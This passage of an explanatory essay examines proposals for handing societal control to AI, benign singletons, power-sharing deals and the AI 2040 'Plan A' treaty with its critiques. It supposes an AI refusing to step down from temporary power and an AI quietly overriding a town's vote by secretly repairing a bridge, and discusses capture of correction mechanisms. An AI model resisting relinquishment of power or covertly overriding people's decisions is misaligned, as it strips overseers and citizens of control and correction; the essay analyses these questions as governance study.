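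Mills connected these views with Dario Amodei's past remarks that people will want to turn life-critical decisions over to AI, and that AI systems might one day lead research and give orders to humans. In a 2024 essay he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. But he had also said that in many cases humans should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that Amodei has often argued for human control, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

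Other AI leaders had already spoken against handing society over to AI, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" at a conference that month, according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026).

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. He said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. He compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, saying that even if a central authority could decide more efficiently, that would not justify giving up self-determination. He distinguished AI that governs society, which he opposes, from AI that completes a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, which he often supports. Mills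 (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, adds that Amodei accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. Axios stood by its report.

Most of the remarks that Mills collected do concern tasks. The economy in which AIs distribute resources is harder to classify, because deciding who gets what is a large part of governing. But Amodei offered it as one possibility, which is not the same as recommending it. His denial also doesn't contradict the report about employees, who can disagree with the head of their company. The number of these employees is unknown, and the sources are anonymous. The companies also had commercial reasons to take sides, because Anthropic had gone public a week earlier and OpenAI and Meta compete with it.

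Others have since disagreed about whether to believe the denial. Mowshowitz finds that it matches Amodei's public statements over the years, and thinks the Axios report framed his position uncharitably. Williams does not believe it, and thinks it is reasonable to infer that Amodei supports handover from his writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Parekh mentions one of these leaders, the co-founder Tom Brown, who said in a 2025 interview that he expected a "handoff". Such statements are evidence of the speakers' own views, but much weaker evidence that Amodei is hiding his.

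### Life under a perfect ruler

Even if an AI ruled perfectly and everyone had agreed to it, people might lack something they need for a good life. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom assumes that technology has reached its limits, AI is safe and the world is well governed, and asks what people would then do. People who lost their jobs could still put effort into hobbies, families and self-improvement, but advanced technology could make much of that effort unnecessary too. Nobody would need to exercise if a drug kept them fit, or to study if a device could put the knowledge into their brain.

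Bostrom thinks much of what people value would survive. People could have more pleasure and richer experiences than anyone has now, and could do things for their own sake. Purpose is harder to provide, because it requires a goal that people can reach only through their own effort. He suggests people could set themselves such goals. A golfer wants to get the ball into the hole with a club, so a robot carrying it there would not help. Other people can also give someone a purpose. If a woman wants her brother to sing at her wedding, a machine with a better voice cannot take his place.

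Zhou's essay gives a small example of AI making effort unnecessary. A friend asked Claude to improve a software-assisted speedrun of Pokémon Blue, an attempt to finish the video game as fast as possible. The friend had never speedrun the game but had a world record after a couple of days of prompting. Players could keep separate records for humans. Chess players did something similar, and people still enjoy chess although computers have beaten the best players for decades.

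In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick proposed the best-known test of whether people want more than pleasant experiences. He imagined a machine that could give someone any experience they liked, such as writing a great novel, while they floated in a tank. He expected people to refuse to plug in for life because they want to do things, not just feel as if they are doing them, and to be a certain kind of person.

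A handover need not deceive anyone in this way, so it is closer to another of Nozick's thought experiments, the "result machine", which makes whatever difference in the real world its user would have made. Someone who wanted to end malaria could switch it on, and malaria would end. Nozick thought the most disturbing thing about such machines was that they would live our lives for us. People dying of malaria would understandably care more about the result than about who achieved it. But his worry becomes more serious once the urgent problems are solved and the machine goes on doing everything else.

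People's reactions to such cases may also reflect attachment to what they know. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine they were already in an experience machine and could leave. Nearly half of those who were told nothing about their real lives chose to stay. Similarly, people who had grown up under a kind AI might find the idea of human government alarming. This weakens the case against handing over control, but their contentment would not prove they had lost nothing.

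Much of the loss of purpose would come from what machines can do, whether or not people kept authority over them. Handing over control would also stop people from deciding together how to live, even if the AI made better decisions for them. In a world with few other serious things to do, people might value politics more than they do now. But their choices would have to matter, which means they could choose badly. Suppose a town votes to keep a beautiful old bridge that the AI correctly predicts will collapse. If the AI lets the vote stand, people may die. If it quietly repairs the bridge, they will be safe, but they will have less control over their town than they thought.

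## What would make a singleton benign

Five conditions recur in proposals for making a singleton benign: good values, a share of power for many parties, room for people to live differently or leave, a legitimate origin, and a way to correct mistakes. Each would help, but a singleton is stronger than anyone who might hold it to these conditions, so it also matters who could enforce them and when.

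### Good values

The people who write a ruling AI's goals might choose badly. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) complains that most people who think about the morality of AI propose a few great principles and never ask what will happen if those principles are wrong. He suggests that the AI should instead work out what humanity would want under better conditions and act on that.

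Yudkowsky gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Handing him box A would respect his decision but not his wish. Yudkowsky uses "volition" to mean what Fred would want if he knew the facts. The AI extrapolates people's volition by predicting what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, "were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. If Fred wants to kill someone out of hatred but believes that hatred never justifies killing, the AI should ignore that wish, because he would disown it once his hatred had faded.

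"Coherent" means that the AI acts only where people's extrapolated wishes agree. A strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60 per cent, so this is not a majority vote. The AI also needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose it predicts that people's distant future selves will probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could understand. It should not fill people's lives with cheesecake, but it might stop them from destroying the cheesecake they have. If human wishes turn out to be too chaotic to predict, it should shut down safely instead of guessing.

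Yudkowsky meant coherent extrapolated volition only as a starting point, which humanity's extrapolated wish could replace with a constitution, a legislature or nothing at all. He also hoped people would have less reason to fight over an AI that consulted everyone.

It would be hard to check the result before the AI took power. Yudkowsky considers appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted future and answer only yes or no. This judge could stop a disaster, but could also stop moral progress. For example, an American of 1800 who saw the year 2000 might have vetoed it because of interracial marriage.

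### Whether idealised wishes would agree

People's wishes might still differ after any amount of reflection. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay in William MacAskill's *Better Futures* series (2025), points out that people start from different values and would choose different ways of reflecting on them. Some would trust their intuitions more, and others would prefer simple theories. Even two people who decided to maximise total happiness could disagree about which experiences are best and what kinds of brain to build to have them.

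If there is an objective moral truth, reflection might lead everyone to it, but it could be so strange that people would refuse to act on it. Many people may not want to obey their idealised selves anyway. Someone buying their partner a birthday present might suspect that, after countless years of ethical thought, they would spend the money on strangers instead, but they would probably still buy the present.

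Yudkowsky's design allows for some disagreement, because the AI is supposed to leave options open where people's wishes diverge. The AI is therefore more at risk of finding little to do than of imposing one group's ideals. People would probably agree that it should prevent extinction, but they might not agree on how to use a billion galaxies.

A benign singleton would almost have to care about people to some degree, because nobody could force it to treat them well. Good intentions are not enough, since a well-meaning ruler can be mistaken. Only the builders, or whoever can stop them, could make sure that the singleton's values were good, and they would have to do so before it gained power.

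### A share for many parties

If people's values will not converge, several groups could each control part of the future. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that they should agree to share before anyone knows who will win the race to superintelligence. For example, a country with a 20 per cent chance of winning and taking everything could instead accept its rivals' offer of a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's power and resources.

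Suppose also that the country values any share at its square root, so each equal increase is worth less than the one before. A guaranteed 20 per cent share is worth √0.2, or about 0.45, while a 20 per cent chance of winning everything is worth 0.2 × √1, or 0.20. The deal is therefore worth more than twice as much as the gamble. A rival with the other 80 per cent chance of winning would also gain from the deal, because its guaranteed share would be worth √0.8, or about 0.89, and its gamble is worth only 0.80.

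A party that values every slice equally gets 0.20 either way and is indifferent. If the race had a 10 per cent chance of destroying everything, the gamble would be worth only 0.18, and that party would prefer the deal. But a party that mainly wanted to dominate might value a share at the square of its size. The deal would then be worth 0.04 and the gamble 0.20, so it would race. The deal therefore appeals least to the parties that would be most dangerous as winners.

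The winner might also break the deal. If the country with the 20 per cent chance won, it would get 0.45 by keeping its promise and 1 by taking everything. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that a winner would no longer have an incentive to share, and that such promises are very hard to make credible, though AI might help. To protect themselves, the parties would have to give up some means of cheating while they were still evenly matched, for example by putting their AI chips under joint control.

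The same opportunity exists within countries, and it may also be brief. Almost all Americans might now agree that no tiny group should be able to seize the government. Once particular people can see that AI is about to give them such power, they will have a reason to resist any limits on it.

A kind dictator could keep people comfortable without sharing power, but if a benign singleton must also give people a real say, power must be shared. That would not be enough to make the singleton benign, because those who share power could divide the world among themselves and neglect everyone else.

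### Trade between different values

*Convergence and Compromise* argues that trade between groups that each had a share of resources might produce a future that is good by many standards, without anyone changing their mind. Suppose one group wants the Milky Way to be a pleasant home for ordinary human life, and another wants to fill as many galaxies as possible with happiness. Each starts with half of 1,000 galaxies. If the first group keeps the Milky Way and gives its other galaxies to the second, the first gets everything it wants and the second ends up with 99.9 per cent of the galaxies.

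Groups with different values could also use the same resources to satisfy both sets of values. If one group cares only about bliss and another only about wisdom, splitting the resources gives each half of what it could have had. If they can instead create a society of wise and blissful people that is 90 per cent as good by each standard, each group gets 90 per cent.

Some values leave little room for trade. For example, if two groups want to devote the universe to worshipping different gods, they cannot easily find a use of it that satisfies both. Such conflicts could become more common as people grow richer, because people who have all the comforts they can use may turn to wishes that have no natural limit. Those wishes are not necessarily generous. Forethought estimates that billionaires give away only about 6 per cent of what their fortunes could earn each year.

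Bargaining also allows threats. Someone who does not care about animals could threaten to torture millions of them unless an animal lover paid. Suppose a given amount of resources can do 100 times as much harm as good. If groups used 1 per cent of all resources to carry out threats, the harm would slightly outweigh the good done with the other 99 per cent. A singleton could forbid such threats everywhere, which is a reason to want one above the trading groups. But Forethought is not sure that everyone would accept a legal system able to prevent threats, or that such a system would last.

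Trade also helps only those who have something to trade. If a few people held all the power, most moral views might have nobody to bargain for them.

### Room to differ and a way out

Even a majority with good values could ban something that only a minority cares about. Letting groups live by their own rules limits the harm from such bans, and letting people leave protects them from their own group. A singleton could be benign without these freedoms, since people might all be happy under one set of rules, but they are a safeguard in case its values are wrong.

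Yudkowsky considers an AI that gives every individual their own wish. He objects that a six-month-old baby does not yet wish to become an adult, so somebody has to decide that babies should grow up. He adds that a collective system could later choose to give everyone a separate world, but people who began in separate worlds would have no way to rewrite the rules between them.

A group that left for a distant galaxy might torture its own members or cheat its trading partners. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* notes that news of cheating might take millions of years to reach everyone who traded with the cheater. One solution, which gives the paper its title, is to send a superintelligent guard with every group of settlers. Settlers could then escape their neighbours but would still be bound by the singleton's basic rules. Before the guard left, someone would have to decide exactly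 what counted as torture or slavery.

### A legitimate origin

A government's origin is an imperfect guide to how it will behave. American occupiers drafted most of Japan's 1947 constitution, and the country has been a democracy ever since. Hitler became chancellor lawfully and then established a dictatorship. A singleton could likewise turn out well despite an illegitimate origin, or badly even if people had voted for it.

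How a singleton forms still matters, because the process can be dangerous and can influence who ends up in control. Bostrom warns that creating a singleton by force would be especially risky if its opponents were powerful, though he adds that trying to prevent one could also be harmful. A violent contest would also favour ruthless people, as revolutions do, and they may not become gentler after winning. Rival states, courts and the public can insist on a fair process only while the singleton still needs them.

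### Stability and correction

Unless a singleton's values were perfect from the start, someone would have to be able to correct it, because a singleton strong enough to keep a good order in place could also keep a bad one in place. But anyone who took over the means of correction could then capture the singleton.

Suppose that in any decade a good order has a 1 per cent chance of being captured by people who misuse it, and a bad order has a 3 per cent chance of being repaired. In the long run, the order will be good 75 per cent of the time. Doubling both chances doesn't change that figure, so openness to change helps only if it makes repair easier by a larger factor than it makes capture easier. A permanent order would do better only if it had a more than 75 per cent chance of being good when people fixed it in place.

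The calculation holds only if those who capture the singleton leave the means of repair intact. If one in ten of them abolished those means, a permanently bad order would become more likely than not after about 9,000 years. The ability to make further corrections is therefore the most important thing to protect.

Constitutional limits are meant to put some rules beyond the reach of ordinary politics. Germany's constitution forbids amendments that would undermine human dignity or democracy. But the American constitution of 1787 barred Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808, and barred amendments to that clause until then. Whether an unchangeable rule does good depends on the people who wrote it. The online book *Liberty by Design* recommends planning for the day when voters elect a would-be tyrant, and suggests that AI could help legislatures and courts keep watch. AI soldiers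 that refused unconstitutional orders would make constitutional limits much stronger, but they would also make any mistakes in those limits harder to correct.

Another approach is to divide control. Suppose five parties each hold a key to the singleton's goals. They decide independently, and each has a 10 per cent chance of supporting a seizure of power and an 80 per cent chance of supporting a necessary repair.

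| Keys needed to make a change | Chance that a seizure of power succeeds | Chance that a repair succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 41% | Over 99.9% |
| Any three | 0.9% | 94% |
| All five | 0.001% | 33% |

Requiring three keys does well on both counts, but the key holders might not decide independently. Any three of them could agree to split the world among themselves and exclude everyone else. Dividing control works best when the holders have different interests and many other people can see what they do.

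Another essay in the *Better Futures* series, *How to Make the Future Better*, supports dividing power at an earlier stage. It suggests that several countries could develop human-level AI together so that no single country dominates afterwards. It argues that even a democracy might become autocratic once it no longer needed its people's labour. It concedes that some such steps could worsen an arms race.

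People could also give a singleton great power for a limited time, as in Goertzel's proposal for an AI Nanny, but the singleton might refuse to step down. Power that expired unless others renewed it would be safer. A recent proposal for a deal between the United States and China applies this idea to AI chips. Each country's chips would stop working unless the other country kept sending coded permission to continue. This would protect both countries as long as neither could secretly make chips that need no permission.

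### AI 2040: Plan A

That proposal is *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. It is a year-by-year story of what its six authors think governments should do, not a prediction. In the story, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author, gave its four principles in an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026). Governments should buy time, make AI research completely transparent, spread AI widely, and keep the process reversible in case the deal breaks down. Each country, rather than a single global regulator, would regulate its own companies, and the others could check what it was doing.

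Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, describes the steps in *Introducing Plan A*. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, find the existing ones and move them to data centres that both sides can inspect. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that this would cover about 98.5 per cent of existing chips. In the early 2030s, both countries raise the permitted level of AI together. In the mid-2030s, they stop at roughly the level of the best human experts and set huge numbers of these AIs to work on alignment inside guarded data centres. By then few people have jobs, and most live on a public dividend.

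The deal doesn't require the two countries to trust each other, because each could destroy the other's computing power if the other cheated. Most American data centres would be in Mongolia, within China's reach, and Chinese ones would be in Canada, within America's. A country that attacked would expect to lose its own computing power in return.

Until about 2040, governments would make the final decisions by bargaining with one another. Then, if people were very confident that the AIs were aligned, they would give them control of what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer", which includes nuclear weapons. Elected and other human leaders would still make policy, but an AI would refuse to launch missiles for a leader attempting a coup. AIs from different countries would settle their conflicts by bargaining.

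This arrangement begins as a multipolar world with a treaty. After the handover of control to the AIs, it would come close to being a singleton if they jointly enforced one settlement that no country could leave. The plan applies shared power, divided control and reversibility during the dangerous years, but the handover could end all three. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review, notes that the plan seems carefully worded to avoid saying the handover would be wise.

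They put the chance that governments adopt something like the plan at 5 to 20 per cent, and Kokotajlo sees about a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe even if they do. Together, these estimates imply about a 4 to 17 per cent chance that governments adopt the plan and avoid total catastrophe. Kokotajlo supports the plan because he thinks every alternative is worse.

### Objections to the plan

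The delay could make a later failure more dangerous. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, by Tom Davidson, points out that the plan holds back AI software while computing power keeps growing, about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Davidson estimates that every tenfold increase would make a runaway burst of AI progress about five times faster. A burst that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040, so someone who broke the deal might win before anyone noticed.

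Davidson also doubts that the injured country would carry out its threat. Fear of retaliation discourages a first nuclear attack, but under Plan A the same fear would discourage a country from punishing a cheat, because it would lose its own data centres too. It might also have to destroy factories and robots that made up most of both economies. He would rather begin by limiting computing power and letting software improve slowly. In *Additional research for Plan A*, a member of the team accepts that this version might be easier to enforce.

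The proposal gives much less detail on how the two governments would settle disagreements. In one episode, Chinese regulators think a new training method is safe and American ones do not, so the two presidents threaten and shout at each other until Xi Jinping gives way. The blogger 1a3orn objects in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* that governments sign agreements partly to avoid such contests, and would be very unlikely to give a rival power over their economies without a procedure for resolving disputes. One of the proposal's authors replied that even a loose arrangement would be much better than the present race, and invited critics to suggest a better one. That is a fair defence of the plan as an improvement, but the missing procedure would determine whose mistakes could be corrected.

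Governments could also use the inspections to control people. If nearly all business and politics passed through AI systems that governments could monitor, governments could watch almost everything people did. The plan includes some privacy protection, but 1a3orn sees little that would make governments respect it. A commenter argued more generally that any plan to spread power has a similar version in which the people carrying it out keep the power, and that they would have every reason to prefer that version. The authors reply that more companies and countries would have advanced AI under their plan than under the alternatives, and that the public would know how developers trained it. This would make it harder to seize power secretly, but it would not stop the governments from openly agreeing to keep more power for themselves.

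Others think ten years is too short. An alternative, "Plan S", is a much longer halt, and Kokotajlo has said it might even be better than Plan A. Alexander argues against waiting too long because treaties weaken over time, chips and algorithms improve, and a country that had hidden 1.5 per cent of its chips could eventually build a dangerous AI. A long delay is safer only if the agreement holds despite these pressures.

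In the epilogue, people receive claims to resources in space and may sell them, so even if everything went well, those who were rich before superintelligence could end up owning much of the universe. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* compares this to Russia in the 1990s, where many citizens sold their shares in state companies cheaply and a few people gained control. It suggests forbidding people to sell their claims, or handing the claims out in stages. One version, which the plan also mentions, would distribute 10 per cent of the resources now, 10 per cent in a century and 10 per cent in a millennium. A mistake in the first round would then leave 90 per cent untouched, though the people who gained from it might have more influence over the next round.
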